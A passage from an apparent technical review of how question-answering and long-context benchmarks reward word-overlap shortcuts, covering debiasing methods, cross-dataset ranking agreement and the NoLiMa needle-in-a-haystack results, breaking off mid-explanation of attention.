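| Smaller BERT, development set | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Larger BERT, development set | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Smaller BERT, test set | +2.7 | −0.1 |
| Larger BERT, test set | +0.5 | −1.4 |

Low-overlap questions are rare, so even a small drop in accuracy on the other questions can outweigh a gain on the low-overlap ones. In the test set, the larger BERT answered about four more low-overlap questions correctly but roughly 150 fewer of the others.

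The gains may not come from lower overlap. After extra training on one generator's high-overlap questions, the smaller BERT scored 73.5 on the low-overlap test questions, almost the same as the 73.6 it scored with synonyms. Differences of this size could also be due to chance.

Newer language models also tend to copy wording from the source text when they write questions and answers. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) found that synthetic questions and answers shared far more word sequences with their supporting sentences than human-written ones did. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), exam questions written with ChatGPT were closer to the course textbook than the instructor's questions were (average similarity 0.21 compared with 0.14). Students still scored lower on the ChatGPT questions, 74% compared with 83%, so the closer wording did not make them easier for people.

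Explicit instructions can help limit word overlap in synthetic queries. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) told its query generator to avoid names and rare words from the source text, then trained a search model on the results. On three of four tasks, the generated queries overlapped with their sources about as much as the benchmark's own deliberately indirect queries did.

### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

Researchers can change the training method instead of the data and check whether the model relies less on a shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) measured this reliance by splitting SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut should help answer and those it should not, then comparing exact-match scores between the two groups.

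Suppose a model scores 85% on questions that the shortcut can answer and 75% on the others, a difference of 10 points. To allow for chance, Mikula and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and calculated a range for each score. Here, the ranges would be about 82.5 to 87.5 and 72 to 78. Their measure is the distance between the ranges, in this case 4.5 points, or zero if they overlap. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, instead uses the relative fall in accuracy, here 10/85, or about 12%.

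Some questions are harder for everyone, so Mikula and colleagues also applied the measure to people's answers. The table compares people with a BERT model trained on SQuAD.

| Feature used to split the questions | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer string | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Distance from the answer to the nearest question word | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Similarity between the question and the answer string | 2.6 | 0.6 |
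| Number of entities in the passage of the type asked for | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Number of words shared by question and passage | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Position of the answer relative to the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Position of the answer sentence | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Answer length affected BERT the most, but it affected people just as much, so it isn't evidence of a shortcut. BERT also did worse on the 1,651 questions, out of 10,570, whose answer was more than seven words from any question word. This distance hardly affected people, which makes it much better evidence of a shortcut. Overlap between the question and the whole passage mattered little by comparison, so the position of the shared words seems to matter more than their number.

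The zero for the position of the answer sentence contrasts with the 2022 experiments, where position was usually the easiest shortcut to learn, but where models trained only on questions with the answer in the first sentence. In ordinary SQuAD data, the answer is often in another sentence, so a model has less to gain from relying on position. Even if a shortcut is easy to learn, a model trained on a more varied dataset may not use it.

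### What three debiasing methods changed

Mikula and colleagues then tried three methods of reducing BERT's reliance on six of these features, one feature at a time. The simplest, resampling, repeats training questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size.

LearnedMixin uses a second model trained to rely on the shortcut. During training, it combines the two models' predictions, so the main model gains little from learning what the second already provides. Suppose the main model gives two possible answers equal probability. If the second model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, simply multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them also gives 0.9, and the training error, −ln 0.9, is only 0.11. If the second model gives it 0.1, the error is 2.3, and training corrects the main model much more. LearnedMixin also learns how much weight to give the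 second model. Researchers remove the second model after training.

The third method, confidence regularisation, trains the main model to match the probabilities of an ordinary model. Where the shortcut model is confident, the method makes those probabilities more even, so the main model learns to be less certain.

The table shows averages over the six features. The last column is the average change in F1 on three other datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to mislead models.

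| Training method | Reliance | Exact match on the harder group | Change in F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | 75.1 | |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.3 |

LearnedMixin reduced reliance the most, but it also lowered scores on the harder questions it was supposed to help with. The gap narrowed because scores on the easier questions fell further. When Mikula and colleagues used it against answer length, reliance dropped from 12.5 to 0.9, far below the human value of 13.6. Exact match on long answers rose by only 1.4 points, while the score on short answers fell by about ten. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if the model gets better at the harder questions, or at least no worse at the easier ones.

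Reducing reliance on one shortcut sometimes increased reliance on another. LearnedMixin lowered reliance on the similarity between question and answer by 2.6 points, but increased reliance on answer length by 3.0 and on the distance to question words by 2.2. It also reduced reliance on two other features. On average, all three methods slightly increased reliance on the features they did not target.

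The results on other datasets are no better evidence that removing shortcuts helps. Confidence regularisation targeting the distance to question words raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points, but reliance on that distance increased from 8.6 to 9.7, so less use of the shortcut cannot explain the gain. Mikula and colleagues suspect that the datasets share some shortcuts, which would allow a model to do better on a new dataset while still relying on them.

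These experiments do not show that debiasing can never work, because each result comes from a single training run, and Mikula and colleagues chose the settings for LearnedMixin and confidence regularisation using only one shortcut. The methods also require researchers to identify the shortcut first. The survey by Ho and colleagues describes an alternative that uses a deliberately weak model to detect unknown shortcuts, on the assumption that such a model learns mainly simple rules.

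Broader training may be more useful. Flan-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, relied less than BERT on the distance to question words, with a reliance of only 1.9. It also scored 83.0 on the harder group of questions for that feature, compared with BERT's 70.7. Part of the improvement may come from Flan-T5's larger size.

### Fine-tuning newer language models

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to Lai and colleagues' on Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on questions from QuAC and placed an irrelevant pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one version, correct answers always contained a particular word, such as "was". In another, correct answers came only from the last 70% of the passage. The table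 shows average accuracy on more varied test questions.

| Pattern in the training data | 10% of examples | 90% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Particular word in the answer | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| Date in the answer | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Answer late in the passage | 43.9% | 32.0% |

These results are for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. Shuieh and colleagues also tested two methods that train a model on preferred and rejected answers. Models trained with these methods were only about 30% accurate on the same three tasks, but their accuracy changed by less than two percentage points as the pattern became more common.

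The position of the answer did the most harm, which fits the earlier finding that models learn position easily. Accuracy stayed steady with the other patterns, but this does not prove that the models ignored them. A model could learn to put "was" in every answer and still be correct, and the test would not detect it. None of the patterns involved words shared by the question and the passage, so the experiment does not show how strongly fine-tuned language models learn to match words.

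## Whether a test on another dataset reveals shortcut use

In these fine-tuning experiments, the researchers knew which patterns the training data contained because they had planted them. Nobody can list every pattern in an ordinary dataset, so researchers usually test a model on a different dataset of the same task. If a model trained on SQuAD also does well on TriviaQA, they assume it has learned to answer questions, not just to exploit SQuAD's patterns. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that this assumption is common and that success on one new dataset does not guarantee success on another.

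*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained systems on six question-answering datasets and the organisers tested them on twelve others. The best system reached an average F1 of 72.5, 10.7 points above a BERT baseline.

A second dataset can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well there. Suppose a model always answers with the name closest to the question's words in the passage. If this rule is right for 80% of the questions in both datasets, the model will score 80% on both, and the second test won't reveal the shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive such conditions for machine-learning benchmarks in general. They conclude that most leading benchmarks probably don't meet them.

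### Training on one dataset and testing on five

In 2020, Sen and Saffari trained a BERT model on each of five datasets and tested every model on all five. All the datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, contained questions that the passage does not answer. The table shows F1 scores.

| Trained on | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
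| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On each dataset's test, the model trained on that dataset did best, by 12 to 25 points. Sen and Saffari conclude that good performance on one dataset does not carry over well to others.

About half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, so a program that never answered would score about 50. Three of the four models trained on other datasets scored between 49.8 and 53.5 on it, so their scores are little evidence that they could read its passages.

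Comparisons of one model's scores across datasets also depend on how hard each dataset is. The model trained on QuAC scored higher on SQuAD than on QuAC. Many QuAC questions make sense only as part of a conversation, and Sen and Saffari left out the earlier turns.

They also measured the share of each question's words that occur in the passage. When this overlap was higher, more of the five models answered the answerable questions correctly, but fewer recognised the unanswerable ones. Kwon and colleagues had found the same pattern within SQuAD 2.0. The pattern could still reflect differences in difficulty, but it shows that high overlap still helps models with answerable questions on datasets they were not trained on.

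### Altering the questions and passages

Sen and Saffari then tested each model on altered questions or passages from its own dataset. In the negation test, they changed questions such as "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader" but kept the original answers, so a lower F1 is better.

| F1 | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 75.6 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 33.3 | 60.1 |
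| Sentences of the passage shuffled | 70.5 | 38.7 | 64.5 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| First half of the question | 36.4 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 25.2 | 43.6 |
| First word of the question | 22.8 | 31.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| No question | 49.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.4 |
| "Really" or a similar word added | 69.5 | 56.5 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 54.8 |
| Question negated | 2.0 | 42.0 | 68.9 | 16.1 | 52.3 |

The model trained on Natural Questions kept 68% of its score when it saw only the first word of the question. Much of this score may come from looking for the right type of answer. A simple program that returned the first person for "who", the first date for "when" and so on reached an F1 of 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD. The SQuAD model scored 49.5 without seeing any question, but this came mainly from the unanswerable questions.

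Shuffling the sentences hardly affected the SQuAD model. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because shuffling leaves each sentence intact and Min and colleagues found that 90% of SQuAD questions can be answered from a single sentence.

In another test, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to some answerable training questions with random text from the same passage. When 90% of the answers to answerable questions were wrong, the SQuAD model still had an F1 of 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training. The TriviaQA model fell from 46.8 to zero. Sen and Saffari infer that some SQuAD questions must be trivially easy. But SQuAD has about 87,000 answerable training questions, so nearly 9,000 correct examples remained, and the model may have learned the task from those.

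A model could do well on the negation test by using a shortcut instead of understanding the question. Four of the models often gave the original answer to the negated question, while the model trained on SQuAD almost never did. However, 85% of the SQuAD training questions containing "n't" had no answer, as did 89% of those containing "never", so the model could have learned to give no answer whenever it saw one of these words.

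Testing on a second dataset could reveal that a model treats questions containing "n't" or "never" as unanswerable. This rule would often fail on Natural Questions, where only 37% of the training questions with "n't" and 34% of those with "never" have no answer. Reliance on word overlap is harder to detect this way, because relevant text tends to share words with the question in any dataset.

### Comparing two rankings

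*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (published in November 2025) tests the assumption on several models at once. If it is correct, the models that do best on other datasets should also be the ones that rely least on shortcuts. The researchers ranked the models both ways and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

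Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D by score on a second dataset, and A, C, B, D from least to most reliant on shortcuts. Of the six pairs of models, five are in the same order in both rankings and one, B and C, is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average.

### Ten models trained on SQuAD

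The researchers chose five of the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and trained five more themselves. All ten were trained on SQuAD. The other datasets were TriviaQA, Natural Questions, NewsQA, AdversarialQA and SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with excerpts from Google results.

They measured reliance on five of the features Mikula and colleagues had studied: shared words, distance to question words, rare words shared by the question and answer, answer length, and entities of the type asked for. For each, they calculated the relative fall in accuracy on SQuAD questions that the shortcut should not help with. Although the paper describes "shared words" as overlap with the answer string, the program it used counts the words the question shares with the whole passage.

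The table compares the ranking on each dataset with the ranking by average reliance. The pair counts come from the published ranks. One or two pairs in each row are tied, and tau includes a small correction for this.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Same order | Opposite order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation set | 37 | 6 | 0.70 |
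| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 24 | 20 | 0.09 |

Another table in the published paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but the ranks support the values shown here.

With only ten models, two unrelated rankings would have a tau between about −0.25 and 0.25 roughly two-thirds of the time, so the results for SearchQA and Natural Questions could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, a model's score on Natural Questions was almost no indication of how much it relied on these shortcuts.

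The high value for TriviaQA is also limited evidence that TriviaQA exposes shortcuts. SQuAD's own validation set, where SQuAD's shortcuts still work, did almost as well, with only two more pairs in the opposite order. This is probably because stronger models answer more questions correctly and also rely less on shortcuts. If so, TriviaQA could rank the models in nearly the right order without exposing any shortcut.

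Very weak models can also raise tau, because they rank last on almost any test. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports a small effect of this kind among 75 search systems, where removing the 15 weakest lowered tau from 0.89 to 0.84. In the question-answering study, BERT was last or nearly last in most rankings. Without it, tau falls from 0.81 to 0.76 for TriviaQA and from 0.09 to −0.08 for Natural Questions, so it is still much higher for TriviaQA.

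### Agreement on individual shortcuts

The average hides large differences between the shortcuts.

| Tau with reliance on | TriviaQA | SQuAD validation set | Natural Questions | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to question words | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Shared words | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Answer length | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.47 | 0.18 |

Even a test on TriviaQA is a poor guide to how much a model relies on words shared between questions and answers. However, the models barely differed in their use of this shortcut. Their accuracy fell by 0.06% to 1.53% on questions where it should not help, so small random variations could change their ranking. Accuracy fell more, by 4% to 12%, on questions where an answer's distance to question words should not help.

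Answer length had the largest effect on most models, whose performance fell by 10% to 17%. But it affects people about as much, so we should not expect a dataset to reveal it as a shortcut.

A ranking can also be right overall but wrong about the best model. A large ELECTRA model had the lowest average reliance, 3.6%, but it ranked first on only one of the five other datasets, SearchQA, where overall agreement was poor. On NewsQA and Natural Questions, a large T5 model with an average reliance of 4.7% ranked first. On TriviaQA, ELECTRA came second by 0.08 percentage points.

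### Do the datasets share shortcuts?

The researchers next trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its reliance on shortcuts, again using SQuAD questions.

| Training dataset | Average reliance |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 3.2% |
| Natural Questions | 3.2% |
| TriviaQA | 15.3% |
| SearchQA | 16.2% |

TriviaQA was useful for testing because it gave the ranking that best matched reliance on the shortcut, but a model trained on it was about five times as reliant on the shortcut as one trained on SQuAD.

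The figures for TriviaQA and SearchQA may overstate the use of shortcuts. Models trained on them are likely to be less accurate on SQuAD, so the same drop in points is a larger percentage of their accuracy. A 10-point drop is 12% of 85 but 20% of 50. Answers in TriviaQA also average only two words, so the model trained on it had few long answers to learn from. But the models trained on NewsQA and Natural Questions had not been trained on SQuAD either, and their reliance was only about 3%, so unfamiliarity with SQuAD alone cannot explain the difference.

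*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* argues that when tests on other datasets fail to reveal shortcut use, part of the reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues had already found that every SQuAD shortcut they measured also appeared in a model trained on at least one other dataset.

However, shared shortcuts do not explain the poor rankings on Natural Questions and SearchQA. Training on TriviaQA encouraged shortcuts almost as much as training on SearchQA, yet TriviaQA gave the best ranking. The researchers suspect the text format is the cause. SearchQA has markers between excerpts and Natural Questions has reference marks, so scores may partly measure how well a model handles these marks.

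Technical details can greatly affect rankings in newer benchmarks too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared the rankings of ten language models on two cybersecurity benchmarks that test the same skills. Tau was only 0.29 for rating the severity of software flaws and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, which may account for much of the disagreement.

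### Evidence that progress carries over

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, found much closer agreement. They compared 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 on 32 benchmarks, training each method separately on every benchmark before testing it there. The ranking on SQuAD had these tau values with five other benchmarks written by people:

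| Benchmark | Tau with SQuAD |
|---|---|
| QAMR (questions about single sentences) | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | 0.84 |
| DROP | 0.77 |

Ten of the methods started from models pretrained on large amounts of text, and all ten beat the other ten on SQuAD. Of the 190 pairs of methods, 100 contain one method from each group. If another benchmark ranked those 100 pairs in the same order as SQuAD and the rest in random order, tau would be about 0.53. The actual values are well above that, so the benefit of pretraining cannot explain all the agreement.

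Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvements were not specific to SQuAD, even though researchers had developed many of the methods on it. This is good evidence that progress on SQuAD was useful elsewhere, but not that the methods avoided shortcuts.

In one of their artificial benchmarks, each passage consists of 150 random words, and the answer is one of them. A program makes the question by taking the words around the answer, replacing some with similar words, dropping others and changing the order. The passage has no meaning, so a model can find the answer only by approximate word matching. Yet the ten methods without pretraining ranked in much the same order on this benchmark as on SQuAD. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models similarly because both reward word matching.

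The pretrained methods ranked differently on the random text than on SQuAD, so word matching alone does not explain their SQuAD ranking. A second artificial benchmark, built from database facts with varied names and relations, agreed with SQuAD on the ranking within both groups. It also lacked natural sentences, but models had to recognise, for example, that "birthplace" and "born in" mean the same thing.

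### Whether the findings conflict

Liu and colleagues retrained each method on every benchmark, so a method that was good at learning any dataset's shortcuts could do well on all of them. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* instead took models trained on SQuAD and tested them on other datasets without further training.

The published ranks of the ten SQuAD-trained models give a tau of only 0.13 between SQuAD and Natural Questions, compared with 0.84 for the 20 retrained methods that Liu and colleagues tested. The choice of models may explain part of this gap. Exact match on SQuAD ranged from 65% to 89% for the 20 methods but only from 81% to 89% for the ten models, and models with similar scores swap ranks more easily.

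Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) pose a more direct challenge in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, because they also tested models without retraining them. They compared more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. For models fully trained on SQuAD, F1 on SQuAD largely predicted average F1 on the other datasets, and two training methods designed to make models more robust brought no noticeable improvement.

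Good scores on several datasets could come from a general reading skill or from shortcuts that work on all of them. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, if a test can expose a harmful shortcut, scores on the old and new data should not have a strong positive correlation.

An average can also hide disagreement on individual datasets. For the ten SQuAD-trained models, the ranking on SQuAD has a tau of 0.72 with the average ranking on the five other datasets, but only 0.13 with the ranking on Natural Questions. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same can happen within a dataset when a single score combines very different examples.

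Boglioni and colleagues tried to separate generalisation from overall ability. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them repeatedly during training on the original dataset and seven others. For each new dataset, they calculated how far a model's score was above or below what they would expect from its performance on the original one. They checked whether a model that did better than expected on one new dataset also did so on another. It did for some pairs of datasets, but for others it did worse than expected, and the pattern varied between models. The experiment did not involve question answering, but it suggests that testing on one new dataset is not enough to establish that a model generalises.

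The results for SQuAD-trained models may not apply to current language models, which usually answer questions without training on a particular dataset. Awadalla and colleagues found that models given no SQuAD examples, or only a few in the prompt, did better on other datasets than fully trained models with the same SQuAD score. On SQuAD, the best fully trained model scored more than 10 points higher than the best model given examples in its prompt, but the two scored about the same on other datasets. Much of the gain from full training was therefore limited to SQuAD, though we can't tell from the scores how much of it came from word matching.

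## Finding a fact in a long text when no words match

Testing a model on another dataset rarely removes word overlap, but researchers can remove it by writing questions that share almost no words with the answer sentence. In 2025, one team did this for long texts, where a model has to find the right sentence among thousands.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long text about other subjects (the haystack) and ask a question that only the needle answers. They can check whether a model uses every part of its input by changing the length of the text and the position of the needle. In Greg Kamradt's 2023 version, the haystack is a collection of essays. The needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" and recommends eating a sandwich in a park. The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?"

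Nine of the question's ten words occur in the needle, so a program could find the needle by choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Some haystacks make this even easier. Jain and Velingker (2026) note in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* that early needle tests, such as those in the RULER benchmark, used filler like "The grass is green", which has little in common with most questions.

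Many models get nearly perfect scores on the usual test of finding a fact in a long text. Chroma, a company that makes search software, warns in its report *Context Rot* that people often take such scores to mean that a model handles every long-text task equally well. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks.

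*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) compares the word overlap in several long-text benchmarks using ROUGE-1 precision, the share of a question's words that also occur in the relevant text.

| Benchmark | ROUGE-1 precision |
|---|---|
| Original needle-in-a-haystack test | 0.905 |
| RULER's question-answering tasks | 0.809 |
| NoLiMa | 0.069 |

The RULER figure is not strictly comparable with the other two because it measures overlap with a whole passage instead of a single sentence.

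### How NoLiMa removes the shared words

One needle in NoLiMa is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The only word they share is "to". Answering requires knowing that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden, which links the question to the needle in one step. In a two-step version, the question is which character has been to the state of Saxony, so answering also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

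The haystacks consist of excerpts from books, which could contain their own clues. A novel might mention Dresden or describe another character's trip there. Modarressi and colleagues therefore first searched the books for words close in meaning to the key words of each question and removed text that could mislead a model. Then they had a language model read the books in small pieces and try to answer the questions. People checked the pieces that seemed to contain an answer and removed any that conflicted with the needle.

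A model that has not learned about the Semper Opera House will fail at any context length. *NoLiMa* therefore gives each model a base score, which measures how well it answers the same questions in texts of at most 1,000 tokens. A high base score shows that the model has learned the necessary facts and can connect them in a short text, so a lower score on longer texts must have another cause.

The benchmark has 58 pairs of questions and needles. Modarressi and colleagues placed each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, for 7,540 tests at each context length.

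### How scores fell with length

All 13 models in the main experiment had a claimed context length of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored at most half their base score. The table shows four of the better-known models.

| Accuracy (%) | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
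| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 86.4 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |

Modarressi and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest tested context at which it keeps at least 85% of its base score. The effective length was 8,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 4,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2,000 for the other two models in the table.

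Long texts also lower scores on questions with high overlap, but by much less. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small models on NoLiMa and on one of RULER's question-answering tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER task | 86.4 | 77.0 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER task | 85.2 | 75.4 | 12% |
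| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 17.2 | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 4.0 | 87% |

The texts in the two tests are equally long, so length alone cannot explain the difference. But NoLiMa also requires outside knowledge, and both models already did badly on it at 4,000 tokens. The comparison therefore shows that length hurts performance more on NoLiMa's low-overlap questions, without showing that the lack of matching words is the reason.

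### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons in writing can supply the missing words itself. If the question is about Dresden, the model might list the city's landmarks, including the Semper Opera House, and then look for them in the text. This should work less well for a question about Saxony, which has many more places to list.

Modarressi and colleagues tested this on the ten hardest question-needle pairs. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step, and also ran three models trained to reason before answering. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is a version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of a larger model.

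| Accuracy on the hardest questions (%) | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.3 | 55.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 97.1 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.9 | 91.4 | 75.5 | 49.4 | 20.7 |
| o3-mini | 98.8 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| o1 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 60.1 | 31.1 |

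Asking Llama to think step by step helped most at moderate lengths, adding 17.5 points at 4,000 tokens but only about one point at 32,000. Even o1, the best of these models, lost more than two-thirds of its base score. All five had base scores above 97, so they could easily make the connection in a short text.

These scores are low partly because Modarressi and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty, as Sugawara and colleagues did for their hard subset of SQuAD.

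### Adding a matching word

If models struggle because the question and the needle share no words, adding a shared word should help. Modarressi and colleagues added one by naming four characters in the question, including the correct answer. The question about Saxony then contained "Yuki", which also occurs in the needle. With this change, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on two-step questions at 32,000 tokens rose from 25.9% to 87.2%.

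Naming four candidates also makes guessing easier, but this explains only part of the gain. If Llama had found the answer in the same 25.9% of cases as before and guessed among the four names in the rest, it would have scored about 44% (25.9 + 74.1/4), which is 43 points below its actual score.

The names could have helped in at least two other ways. They may have led Llama to the needle, where it could check whether the Semper Opera House is in Saxony, which is easier than thinking of the opera house while searching for Saxony. Or they may have revealed the answer. If the three wrong names appear nowhere in the haystack, a program can find the right one by searching for all four and ignoring the rest of the question. A fairer test would put all four names in the text, each in a sentence about a different place.

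A matching word can also lead a model to the wrong sentence. In another experiment, Modarressi and colleagues added a distractor that contained the question's key word in an unrelated context, such as a newspaper article about Dresden. GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. A careful reader could easily dismiss these distractors, because they contained no claim that anyone had been to Dresden. The misleading sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages, by contrast, contained a false answer of the right type.

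Distractors can cause errors even without matching words. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma with four kinds of added text. In one kind, the names closely resembled those in the relevant text, with an average overlap of 0.317, compared with at most 0.010 in the other three. The only statistically clear drop in accuracy was 11 points, for Claude, and it came from text with the same format as the relevant text but almost no overlap in names. But many of the longer requests to Claude and Gemma failed, so the experiment may have missed smaller effects.

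### Missing words or a harder connection?

NoLiMa's questions share almost no words with the needle, but Chroma calculates that 72.4% of the question-needle pairs also require a fact that is not in the text. Chroma argues that the benchmark therefore comes closer to testing two skills, outside knowledge and search without matching words, than to testing the search alone.

The base score does not fully separate the effect of text length from the effect of having no matching words. It shows that a model can connect the Semper Opera House with Saxony when the needle is one of a few dozen sentences. In a long text, the model must find that connection among thousands of sentences, many of them loosely related to Saxony because they mention Germany or a river, for example. This could become harder with length even if the question and needle shared a word.

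The difference in how well models answer one-step and two-step questions is evidence that the connection between question and needle matters. Neither kind of question shares any important words with the needle, so models should do about equally well on both if only word overlap mattered. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on part of NoLiMa in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. One of their needles is "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The one-step question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-step question asks which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod.

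They first used a learned retriever from OpenAI to rank every line of the haystack by its similarity to the question. The table shows how many top-ranked lines they had to keep to include the needle for every question.

| Length of haystack | Lines in haystack | Lines needed, one-step | Lines needed, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 characters | 66 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 characters | 584 | 10 | 92 |
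| 1,000,000 characters | 5,730 | 96 | 890 |

Each number is a worst case, determined by a single badly ranked needle. Still, in the longer haystacks, two-step questions required roughly nine times as many lines as one-step questions, although neither kind had useful words to match. Two-step questions required about 15% of the lines at every length, so the number of lines ranked above the needle grew with the haystack.

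Banerjee and colleagues also tried supplying the missing fact by adding a second needle, which said that brandade is a fish-based dish. They added a similar one for questions about cappuccino. With the second needle, the model GLM-5.2 answered 79% of the two-step questions correctly. With only one needle, it averaged about 49% over nine of the tested lengths. But the second needle also contained the question's key word, so this experiment does not isolate the connection either.

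Chroma came closer to isolating the effect of the match between question and needle. It used needles that all answered their question but varied in their similarity to it, which it measured with embedding models that turn texts into vectors. Accuracy fell faster with length when the similarity was lower. Embedding similarity reflects meaning as well as shared words, so the result shows that a weak match makes long texts harder, but it doesn't show that the match has to be in the wording.

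A task can also get harder while the text stays the same length. Jain and Velingker gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models lists of random letter strings, each about 128,000 tokens long. The models generally did worse when they had to find five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order than when they had to find neighbouring strings that contained certain letter sequences. A program could find the letter sequences by checking each string separately, but finding strings in alphabetical order requires comparing them with one another.

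To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need questions with a shared word and questions without one, and each group would need some questions that require an outside fact and some that don't. None of these studies includes all four kinds at several context lengths.

### The explanation in terms of attention

Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. Attention gives every token a score *s*, based on how well it fits what the model is looking for, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

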